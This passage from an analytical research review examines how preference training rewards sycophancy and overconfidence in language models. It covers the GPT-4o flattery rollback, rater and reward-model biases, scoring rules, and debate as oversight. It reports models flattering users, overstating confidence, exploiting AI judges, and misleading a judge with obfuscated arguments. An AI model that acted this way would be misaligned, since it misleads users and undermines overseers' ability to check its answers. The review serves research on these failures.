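Both versions require the developer to know which of the users' beliefs are false. This knowledge makes the corrected reward depend on the truth, as any incentive-compatible reward must. A penalty on all agreement would also punish the model for agreeing with true beliefs. The developer also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model may learn during training to imply agreement in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but they cite an experiment in which Papadatos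 and Freedman reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

### Users' ratings and hired raters' comparisons

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they hold the same false belief themselves. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it. Their conjecture is a reason to distinguish hired raters' feedback from users' feedback. A hired rater compares two answers under the developer's instructions and often has no stake in the question, while a user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down judges a single answer to their own question.

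The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product involved users' ratings. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

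The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A week after the launch, OpenAI said it believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings had probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI gave no measurements to support it. It also did not disclose what the primary signal consisted of. If that signal included hired raters' comparisons, they would have helped limit sycophancy in this case.

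Before the launch, OpenAI had let a small number of users try the update, and they seemed to like it. The model's behaviour generally looked good in other tests too, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. Users' approval was both part of the reward and a check on the result, so a model that had learned to win approval would pass that check.

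In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. By Gentzkow and Shapiro's reasoning, measuring satisfaction later helps only if users have learned by then whether the answer was true. Someone who acts on bad advice may find out within weeks, but a user told that the brain myth is correct may be just as satisfied a year later.

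*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three datasets of human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, users vote on answers to their own questions. In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries and is meant to capture diverse values. An AI judge rated how strongly each answer agreed with the user. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

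| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement concerns valid claims, where agreeing is right. This weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally like agreement. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model could still learn the wrong rule from such data. If most users in a dataset are right, "agree with the user" predicts the choices well, and the reward model may also apply it to users who are wrong.

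The figures only partly support the conjecture about users who judge their own conversations. On invalid moral and interpersonal claims, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement far more than either group of annotators did. Across all claims, though, the HH-RLHF crowdworkers favoured it slightly more than the voters did. The datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and answering models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who did the rating.

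Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured sycophancy in 14 language models. They wrote 3,298 messages for fictional users, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing when it shouldn't, and had an AI judge flag inappropriate agreement. The judge's verdict matched the majority of three human labels on 92 percent of 299 test items. Placing a profile of the fictional user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. An earlier conversation that revealed a user's personality also raised the rate, even if the conversation came from a different user. A long neutral text lowered the rate slightly.

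Like Prendergast's worker, a model that knows more about the person judging it reports less of what it would otherwise have said. The experiment doesn't show that training on preferences caused this. To test that, the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from an AI judge. Some of the judge's grading instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and others played them down. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 3 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasized these values than when they played them down. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

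## Why a rater who knows the answer can still reward overconfidence

Raters who know the facts can still reward a model for claiming more certainty than it has. If raters knew every answer, they would have no false beliefs for the model to agree with, and a preference reward could favour true answers over false ones, but it could still fail to favour accurate expressions of confidence.

Suppose the answering model again believes with probability p that a museum opens on Mondays, and reports a probability q. This time the rater has phoned the museum. She sees the model's report next to a rival report and picks whichever is closer to the truth, which counts as 1 if the museum is open and 0 if it's closed. Let F(q) be the share of rival reports below q, and assume that exact ties are too rare to matter. If the museum is open, the model's report beats every lower one, so its win rate is F(q).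 If the museum is closed, it beats every higher one, so its win rate is 1 − F(q). The expected win rate is therefore

$$p\,F(q) + (1-p)(1-F(q)) \;=\; (1-p) + (2p-1)\,F(q)$$

When p is above one half, 2p − 1 is positive, so the win rate rises with F(q), which is highest at q = 1. A model that finds "yes" only slightly more likely than "no" does best by reporting certainty. When p is below one half, it does best by reporting 0.

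If the rival reports are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then F(q) = q and the formula becomes the linear rule, which rewards exaggeration. With p = 0.7, reporting 0.7 wins 58 percent of comparisons and reporting 1 wins 70 percent. A different spread of rival reports changes the size of exaggeration's advantage but not its direction. If the rival reports are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, the honest report wins 50 percent of comparisons and any report above 0.8 wins 70 percent.

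The rater can't fix this by grading more carefully. She might score both reports by Brier's quadratic rule, which is proper, and pick the one with the higher score. But once she knows the outcome, the report closer to it always scores higher, so her picks stay the same. The quadratic rule discourages exaggeration through the size of its penalties. A report of 1 beats a report of 0.7 by 0.09 points if the museum is open, and loses by 0.51 if the museum is closed. A pick records only which report scored higher, so the small gain and the large loss each count as one comparison.

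Fitting a reward model to these picks doesn't recover the sizes either. The rater's picks when the museum is closed are the reverse of the picks when it's open, so if we set the average score to zero, a report that scores s(q) when the museum is open scores −s(q) when it's closed. Its expected score is (2p − 1)s(q). Since s(q) rises with q, reporting certainty again earns the highest expected score whenever p is above one half.

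### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests have the same problem when only the best forecaster wins a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster thinks an event has an 80 percent chance of happening and another thinks it has a 90 percent chance. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20 percent likely. If she instead reports anything above 90 percent, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80 percent likely.

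No deterministic forecasting contest, meaning one whose winner depends only on the reports and outcomes, can be strictly incentive-compatible. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, so the contest can't always make the honest report strictly better than every other. Some contestants exploit this. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, told the organizers that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games. He then looked for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

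Witkowski and colleagues solve this by picking the winner with a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning is a strictly proper scoring rule. With two forecasters and quadratic scores, for example, the first could win with a probability of one half plus half the difference between their scores. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.7 probability, and whose rival reports 1, expects to score 0.79 by reporting honestly, against the rival's 0.70, and so wins 54.5 percent of the time. But the less accurate forecaster often wins. Another version holds a separate lottery for each of many independent events and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The probability that it picks the most accurate forecaster approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

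### When noisy choices make honesty optimal

A rater who sometimes picks the worse report can act much like this lottery. Suppose she knows whether the museum is open and values each report by a strictly proper scoring rule S. She chooses with Bradley–Terry noise, so she picks report A over report B with probability σ(a[S(A) − S(B)]), where a larger a means that she is more consistent. A fitted lead equals the log-odds of her choices, so with unlimited comparisons the reward is

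$$r(q,\text{outcome}) = a\,S(q,\text{outcome}) + c$$

where c is the same for every report on the prompt. Neither c nor the positive factor a changes which report is best, so the model does best by reporting its belief.

The noise matters because it shows how strongly she prefers one report to another. The table gives the results for a rater with quadratic values who compares reports of 0.7 and 1 when the model's belief is 0.7.

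| Consistency a | Picks 1 if open | Picks 0.7 if closed | Expected win rate of 0.7 | Expected lead of 0.7 in fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 62% | 52% | 0.09 |
| 10 | 71% | 99.4% | 50% | 0.9 |
| 20 | 86% | 99.996% | 40% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 99.99% | 100% | 30% | 9 |

As the rater becomes more consistent, the honest report wins less often, although its fitted score remains higher. A developer who uses the win rate itself as the reward would therefore bring back the incentive to exaggerate. Fitting scores avoids this in theory, but the result depends on the rater's rarest mistakes. To estimate how much worse she thinks the confident wrong report is, the developer needs to observe her preferring it, which happens about once in 27,000 comparisons at a = 20. A more reliable rater makes this mistake even less often, so the estimate is harder to obtain.

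The rater's values also have to be quite unusual for the reward to favor honest confidence. Under any smooth proper scoring rule, if the model slightly raises its reported probability q of a yes, the loss when the answer is no must be q/(1 − q) times the gain when the answer is yes. The loss must be nine times the gain at 90 percent, and 99 times at 99 percent. An instruction to pick the more helpful answer doesn't specify anything like this. If the rater values closeness to the truth, so that gains and losses are equal, the fitted reward is the linear rule and the model does best by claiming certainty.

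The rater must also be equally consistent whether the museum is open or closed. If she is twice as consistent when it is open, a model with quadratic rewards and a belief of 0.7 that it is open gets the highest expected reward by reporting 0.82. If she likes confident reports whatever the outcome, that shifts the best report upwards in the same way as the confidence bonus considered earlier.

Finally, the reward model also has to be able to determine the answer. If it can't determine whether this particular museum is open, its score for a report is roughly an average over the two possibilities. The highest-scoring report is then the reward model's own probability that the museum is open, not the answering model's.

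### Assertive wording and the errors raters notice

Most answers express confidence in words, not numbers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how such wording affects raters' judgements of truth. They asked five language models to summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Some prompts included a hidden instruction to sound authoritative and persuasive, and others included one to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked which answers contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

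| Hidden instruction | Answers that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors less than a tenth as often as the researchers did when answers were assertive, but more than half as often when answers were cautious. The assertive answers looked the most accurate even though they contained the most errors. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels may be somewhat biased, and they describe these labels as an estimate of the true error rates. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

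These crowdworkers didn't know the answers, but their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Checking takes more effort than noticing a refusal, and the crowdworkers agreed with one another less about factual errors than about refusals. Developers therefore can't assume that raters with access to the facts will check them, especially when an answer sounds confident.

Assertive answers also received higher scores for overall quality from a separate group of crowdworkers (the correlation was 0.68). Hosking and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell which causes which, because good answers may sound more assertive. In an earlier experiment, they compared the effects of ten kinds of error on the overall scores of 900 answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers who had just checked an answer for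 errors gave scores that depended more on those errors, so asking raters to check facts before they choose may help.

Hosking and colleagues also offer preliminary evidence that preference training makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked, had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores. The comparison still shows that an answer can score well for quality without sounding so sure.

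### Reward models that favour stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor answers that state high confidence. They used RewardBench, a public test set of answer pairs in which one answer is labeled chosen and the other rejected. They made two copies of an answer and added a confidence score out of 10 to each, using a random number from 7 to 10 for one copy and from 0 to 3 for the other. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether the original answer was chosen or rejected. The bias was weaker when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence score.

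Preferring the confident copy of an answer is reasonable only when the answer is good. But the reward models' preference for confident copies of bad answers doesn't show that raters wanted it. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no explicit confidence scores, so the reward models must have generalized from other features of the data. A plausible source is a link between confident wording and high ratings, like the one Hosking and colleagues found.

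They then tested the effect of training a model on such a reward. The table shows the calibration error of Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, when it answered without reasoning first. In ordinary preference training, no prompt asked for a confidence score. For the next column, a quarter of the single-question prompts asked for one, and the same reward model scored the whole reply, including the stated confidence. The last two columns show two proposed corrections.

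| Test set | Before | Ordinary training | Training that asks for confidence | Corrected reward model | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Object counting | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
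| Professional knowledge | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary preference training made calibration worse, but their figures are mixed. Llama3-8B's calibration error fell on four of the six test sets, and on five of six when the model reasoned step by step. Mistral-7B's error rose slightly on five of six without reasoning. The results are mixed partly because calibration error also falls when a model becomes more accurate. On GSM8K with reasoning, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 55 to 74 percent and its error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence must have averaged about 98 percent before training and nearly 100 percent after.

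Training in which the model was asked for a confidence score is a better test of the incentive, because the reward model scored the stated confidence. After this training, the error was higher on five of the six test sets, or nine of twelve if we include the runs with reasoning. These results fit the theory better than those from ordinary training, though the effect was often small and the model was already badly overconfident at the start.

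The first correction retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The second removes the stated confidence s, on a scale from 0 to 1, scores the rest of the answer, and compares that score r with a running average m of recent scores. The reward becomes

$$r + 2\,(r-m)(s-0.5)$$

Both corrections reduced calibration error, and neither needs an answer key. But the second reward is linear in s, so a model that maximizes it should state full confidence whenever it expects an above-average score and zero confidence otherwise. Neither correction distinguishes true answers from popular ones. On the brain question, a reward model that scores the myth above average would also reward confidence in it.

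### Calibration before and after preference training

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave an early and widely cited example of calibration getting worse. On part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, OpenAI compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options with how often those options were right. The calibration error rose from 0.007 before the training that included RLHF to 0.074 after.

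This result concerns the probabilities a model uses to pick its words, not the confidence it states to a user. A reward for correctness alone pushes these probabilities towards 0 or 1, even if the model never claims to be certain. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, who found that the stated confidence of models trained with RLHF was better calibrated than their word probabilities.

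Later research on smaller models found a similar change. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The original model and one trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version that also went through direct preference optimization was significantly miscalibrated. The paper's explanation is that only the first two were trained with a proper loss. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that direct preference optimization gave the worst calibration of the methods it compared. According to *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), the method widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers instead of matching how often each answer occurs, which pushes the model towards overconfidence in the preferred ones.

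Results for the commercial models of 2026 vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models for their confidence on multiple-choice questions and graded it with the Brier score, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored best, at 0.103, and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367. Two models scored better than the human tester. Larger models and those that reasoned more were generally better calibrated, but newer models weren't always better than older ones.

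*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a large gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and its accuracy. On the easier version of the paper's questions, the model stated at least 90 percent confidence in 123 answers. Its confidence in these averaged 98.5 percent, but only 82.9 percent were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same version and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Under the quadratic rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence would lower its score by only about 0.02 points per answer, so even a proper scoring rule gives a fairly weak incentive to correct a gap of this size.

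A model can also rank its answers well while overstating its confidence in all of them. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability for each. They removed 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. In about 71 percent of pairs made up of one conjecture it settled and one it didn't, the model had given the settled one the higher probability. Adding 20 points to every probability wouldn't change that figure, because it depends only on their order, as a rater's picks do.

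None of these tests shows how much of the overconfidence comes from preference training. Commercial models go through several kinds of training, and rewards checked by a program can also cause overconfidence. But Claude Opus 4.6's underconfidence shows that modern training need not make a model overconfident.

### Adding a scoring rule to a correctness check

The most direct remedy is to make the reward depend on the stated confidence through a proper scoring rule. Damani and colleagues did this by subtracting a Brier penalty from the correctness reward. When they trained on 15,000 math problems, calibration error was much lower with the combined reward than with the correctness reward alone (0.10 versus 0.26), as it was on HotpotQA, while accuracy was nearly the same (72.7 versus 72.9 percent).

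Their other experiments show that most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the model trained only on correctness to reason about its uncertainty barely reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA, from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier term had an error of only 0.09 even when it skipped that reasoning. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right, did nearly as well as the combined reward on HotpotQA (0.07 against 0.03) and equally well in mathematics. The combined reward did better than the classifier on unfamiliar kinds of question, though not by much for the models trained on HotpotQA (0.21 against 0.24). On those questions the model could still be confident in contradictory answers. When the researchers sampled several answers to one question, the model's confidences in the different answers often added up to more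 than 100 percent.

Other researchers have since varied the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the reward of correctness minus the Brier score, but uses confidence stated both during the reasoning and with the final answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) samples several answers to each question and uses the share that are right to set a target confidence for each answer. It then replaces the model's stated confidence with this target in the training examples. The paper proves that, on average over a question's answers, the true chance of being right still scores best against these targets under any strictly proper rule.

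All these methods, and the classifier, require the developer to know which answers are correct. Damani and colleagues compared each HotpotQA answer with a stored one, word for word, and used a program to check the mathematics. A paragraph of ordinary conversation, like an answer to the brain question, is much harder to check. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* describes a scheme closer to this case. The model states its confidence in each sentence, and a logarithmic rule scores that confidence against a judgement of whether the sentence is factually correct. A proper scoring rule like this one rewards the model for predicting the outcome it is scored against, which here is the judgement. A model that knows the judge believes the brain myth therefore scores best by stating the myth with nearly 100 percent confidence.

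## Whether competition between two answerers restores truth-telling

A rater who can't check an answer may still learn something when two answers disagree. If one model knows the answer and the other is making it up, she can judge which one seems to know. Economists have studied what people say when they are rewarded for seeming well informed. The results are discouraging for a single speaker, but a recent paper finds that two competing speakers can do better.

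### One speaker with a reputation

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, model an expert who receives private evidence about a fact and reports to a listener. The talk is "cheap" because the expert can send any message without direct penalty, and the message proves nothing. The listener later learns the fact, compares it with the report and revises her opinion of how good the expert's information is. The expert wants that opinion to be as high as possible.

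This listener is better off than most raters because she eventually learns the truth. Even so, the paper proves that in equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given what the other does, the expert almost never fully reveals his evidence. He does so only when evidence and ability are related in a very particular way.

Suppose everyone expects a museum to have 100,000 visitors next year. An expert's research points to 140,000, but he knows his research is imperfect, so his best estimate is 120,000. If the listener takes his report to be the raw result of his research, she will think best of him when it lands close to the eventual figure, so he reports 120,000. If she allows for this, she will take a report of 120,000 to mean that his research pointed to 140,000. He then does better to report 110,000, which she will read as 120,000. No matter how she corrects for his caution, he has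 a reason to move closer to what she already expected. In equilibrium, he can credibly convey only something less precise than his evidence, such as "more than usual".

With a yes-or-no question, the expert reveals his evidence only if the listener's starting belief isn't too strong. If his evidence is right 70 percent of the time, he reveals it when the listener initially gives "closed on Mondays" a probability between 30 and 70 percent. But 80 percent of museums close on Mondays, so an expert whose evidence points to "open" still believes "closed" with 63 percent probability, and says "closed". This is honest as a one-word answer, but if he could state a probability, he would claim 90 percent, which is what an expert whose evidence pointed to "closed" would believe.

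The expert leans towards what the listener expects, like Prendergast's yes men and Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspapers. Adding more experts doesn't necessarily help. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that even experts who care about how they compare with one another have the same incentives as a single expert, if their evidence is independent given the fact and each maximizes their expected payoff.

### Two speakers and a judge who picks one

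Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, change the setup so that exactly one of two speakers is informed and the judge picks a speaker instead of only forming an opinion of each. In their main model, the informed speaker knows the truth, the other knows nothing, and the judge has a rough impression of her own.

For example, suppose the question is "What percentage of this museum's visitors come from abroad?" and every figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely to be correct. The judge's impression is off by up to 25 points in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. Both speakers answer at the same time, without knowing her impression. She wants to pick the informed speaker, and each speaker wants to be picked. An answer counts as plausible if it is within 25 points of her impression.

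Suppose for now that the informed speaker tells the truth and the uninformed one names a figure at random. The true answer is always plausible. The random answer is implausible in 58 percent of cases, and the judge then knows whom to pick. In the other 42 percent, both answers are plausible. Her impression fits both equally well, and each speaker is equally likely to name any given figure, so she has an even chance of being right whichever she picks.

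How she breaks these ties doesn't affect her accuracy as long as the speakers behave this way, but it affects what they want to say. If she splits ties evenly, the uninformed speaker's chance of being picked is half the chance that his answer is plausible. A figure in the middle is plausible more often than one at the edge, because more of the possible true figures lie near it.

| Invented answer | Chance that it is plausible | Chance of being picked if she splits ties evenly | How often she must pick it when plausible to make all answers equally good |
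|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 25% | 42% |
| 25 or 75 | 44% | 22% | 48% |
| 0 or 100 | 25% | 12.5% | 83% |

With an even split, the uninformed speaker would therefore always say 50. This is pandering, or saying what the judge is likely to find believable. But if he always says 50, any other plausible answer must come from the informed speaker, so the judge should pick that answer every time instead of splitting evenly. Saying 50 would then be a poor choice for the uninformed speaker, so the even split can't be part of an equilibrium.

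To keep him naming figures at random, the judge has to make every figure equally good for him. Extreme answers are seldom plausible, so she must favour them when they are. At the required rates, shown in the last column of the table, each figure has a 20.8 percent chance of being picked. Several rules achieve this. Under one, the chance that she picks the more extreme answer in a tie depends only on how far that answer is from 50. If her impression is 70 and the answers are 60 and 90, she picks 90 about 76 percent of the time.

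Under this rule, the informed speaker does best by telling the truth rather than exaggerating. The rule gives every figure the same average chance of winning a tie, but a false figure will sometimes be implausible, while the true one never is.

The judge picks the informed speaker 79 percent of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other arrangement can raise this figure, even if the judge commits to a rule beforehand or lets the speakers answer each other at length. If the speakers take turns, so that the second hears the first, and the judge's impression is accurate to within 12.5 points, she does worse in every equilibrium in which the informed speaker is truthful.

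The result differs from the one for a single expert because a judge who picks between two speakers can choose how to break ties. When a speaker's reward is the listener's belief about him, two equally credible speakers must get the same reward. If the judge has to pick one of them, she can favour the less expected answer without ever choosing a speaker she finds less credible.

### From the model to preference training

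Hörner and Onuchic apply their model to chatbots. The informed speaker is a system with access to the source or tool that a question requires, and the uninformed one is a system that lacks it but can produce a plausible answer. They conclude that comparing the two can be enough to keep the informed system reporting truthfully. This is a reason to compare answers rather than rate them separately, but several of the model's assumptions fit preference training poorly.

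The game has many equilibria, and the theorem describes the one that is best for the judge. In another, neither speaker says anything informative and the judge picks at random. In a third, the informed speaker reveals only whether the figure is above or below 50. The theorem doesn't show which of these a training algorithm would reach.

Even in the best equilibrium, the uninformed speaker makes up every answer. His invented figures vary as much as the true ones and win about a fifth of the time. The judge has to pick one of the speakers, and the uninformed speaker has to name a figure, so he can't gain anything by admitting ignorance. When true figures cluster in the middle, or when the judge already thinks he is more likely to be the expert, his invented answers move towards the middle. The reward therefore encourages truthful answers only from the speaker who knows more.

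Truth-telling also survives when both speakers are imperfectly informed, as long as the less informed one sees a degraded copy of the other's evidence. If each has seen a different source, the proof no longer holds. This may well be the case for two language models with different training data and search results.

The judge must also favour the less expected answer by the right margin, which depends on how accurate her impression is. She is indifferent in these cases, so she has no reason of her own to follow the rule. If her impression is 70 and the answers are 60 and 90, she may pick 60 because it is closer. The raters studied by Sharma and colleagues leaned away from the rule, towards answers that agreed with the user.

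Fitting a reward model causes a further problem, even if every judge follows the rule perfectly. A reward model scores each answer without access to the rival answer or the judge's impression. If it can't predict a museum's true figure, its score for an answer averages over all the figures that might be true. In the example, an invented answer wins 21 percent of the time, whatever its figure. A true "100" wins 96 percent of the time, because few invented answers are plausible beside it, while a true "50" wins 71 percent. Since each answer is equally likely to be true or invented, "100" wins 58 percent of its comparisons and "50" wins 46 percent. A Bradley–Terry reward ranks answers by win rate, so a model trained on this reward would score highest by always answering "0" or "100", even when it could give the true figure.

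Giving the reward model the true figure would reduce this problem but not remove it. Suppose the true figure is 85 and the invented answer is 90. Both are plausible in 90 percent of cases, and in those cases the judge picks 90 about 76 percent of the time, so 90 wins 68 percent of all comparisons between the two. A reward fitted to these comparisons scores 90 higher than 85. The informed speaker in the game has no such incentive to invent a figure, because his rival names figures at random and he never has to compete with someone else's true answer.

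Finally, the two answers in a preference dataset often come from the same model, so neither answerer is better informed than the other. In a preliminary experiment with mathematics problems, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge compare two solutions from one model. The solution the judge preferred earned a reward of 1, and the other earned 0. The researchers had hoped that a correct solution would make it harder for an incorrect one to fool the judge. But the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, because the judge's picks depended on things other than correctness.

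### Debate before a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a competition in which the answerers also argue. Two AI systems defend opposing answers before a judge who may know much less than either, and training rewards whichever convinces the judge.

Longer exchanges can't help the judge in Hörner and Onuchic's model, because nothing the speakers say there proves anything. Arguments can help when they lead to something she can check. One debater might quote a museum's opening hours to show that it opens on Mondays, and the other might point out that the quoted line covers only August. Each round narrows the dispute, ideally until the judge can settle what remains herself. Irving and colleagues compared this with results in complexity theory. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick checks can correctly answer any question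 in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Debate with real judges also requires the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If this holds, a model that can choose its answer does best by giving the one it believes, because a capable opponent would expose a false one.

The assumption can fail if a dishonest debater builds a long argument whose flaw is too hard to find. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) recounts this problem, which Barnes described in 2020 and researchers call obfuscated arguments. For instance, a debater might turn a simple claim about arithmetic into claims about whether certain huge numbers are prime. The opponent may be sure that something is wrong but unable to show the judge where.

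### What judges learned from debates

Early experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can usually question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in studies from 2023 and 2024 were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In one of these studies, Khan and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a text that the judges couldn't see. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that both human and AI judges in that study became more accurate as the debaters got stronger.

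*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives two reasons for caution about this early work. Debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the text themselves, so some of it probably came from debaters quoting useful passages rather than from better checking. And forcing a consultant to defend a false answer makes consultancy look worse than it would if the model could argue for its own answer. The paper also describes a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight as games. For a given gap in ability, debate let the weaker side succeed most often, but every method did worse as the stronger side improved.

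Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate could correct false beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false claims about ten little-known technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite claims in three short turns each. By design, about half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the subject. The table shows how often judges picked the true claim. The AI judges in the table were not told what to believe.

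| Judge and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for people was statistically significant, and these judges could read all the text the debaters could. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to these average rates would put the true claim 0.35 below the false one before debate and 0.31 above it after. But people who had read a debate still picked the false claim 42 percent of the time, and the false side could still win regularly on some claims despite the average. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy after debate to 65 percent.

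AI judges benefited much less reliably. GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were significant, while Claude Sonnet 4's fall narrowly missed significance. In another experiment, the researchers instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or a false general belief, had them read a debate and then let them discuss it in panels of seven. Judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time but switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1 and 27.8 percent respectively. Carro and colleagues suggest that the result for identical judges could challenge the assumption that lies are harder to defend than to refute, but note that the judges given false beliefs may simply have held on to them more firmly.

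Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model solved programming or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Compared with consultancy, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models, where the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. It made no difference in the other two. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. The researchers say that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement.

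### Training on the outcome of debates

These experiments show what judges learn from debates, but not how models change when they are rewarded for winning. Kenton and colleagues trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both solver and critic on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the rest. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results.

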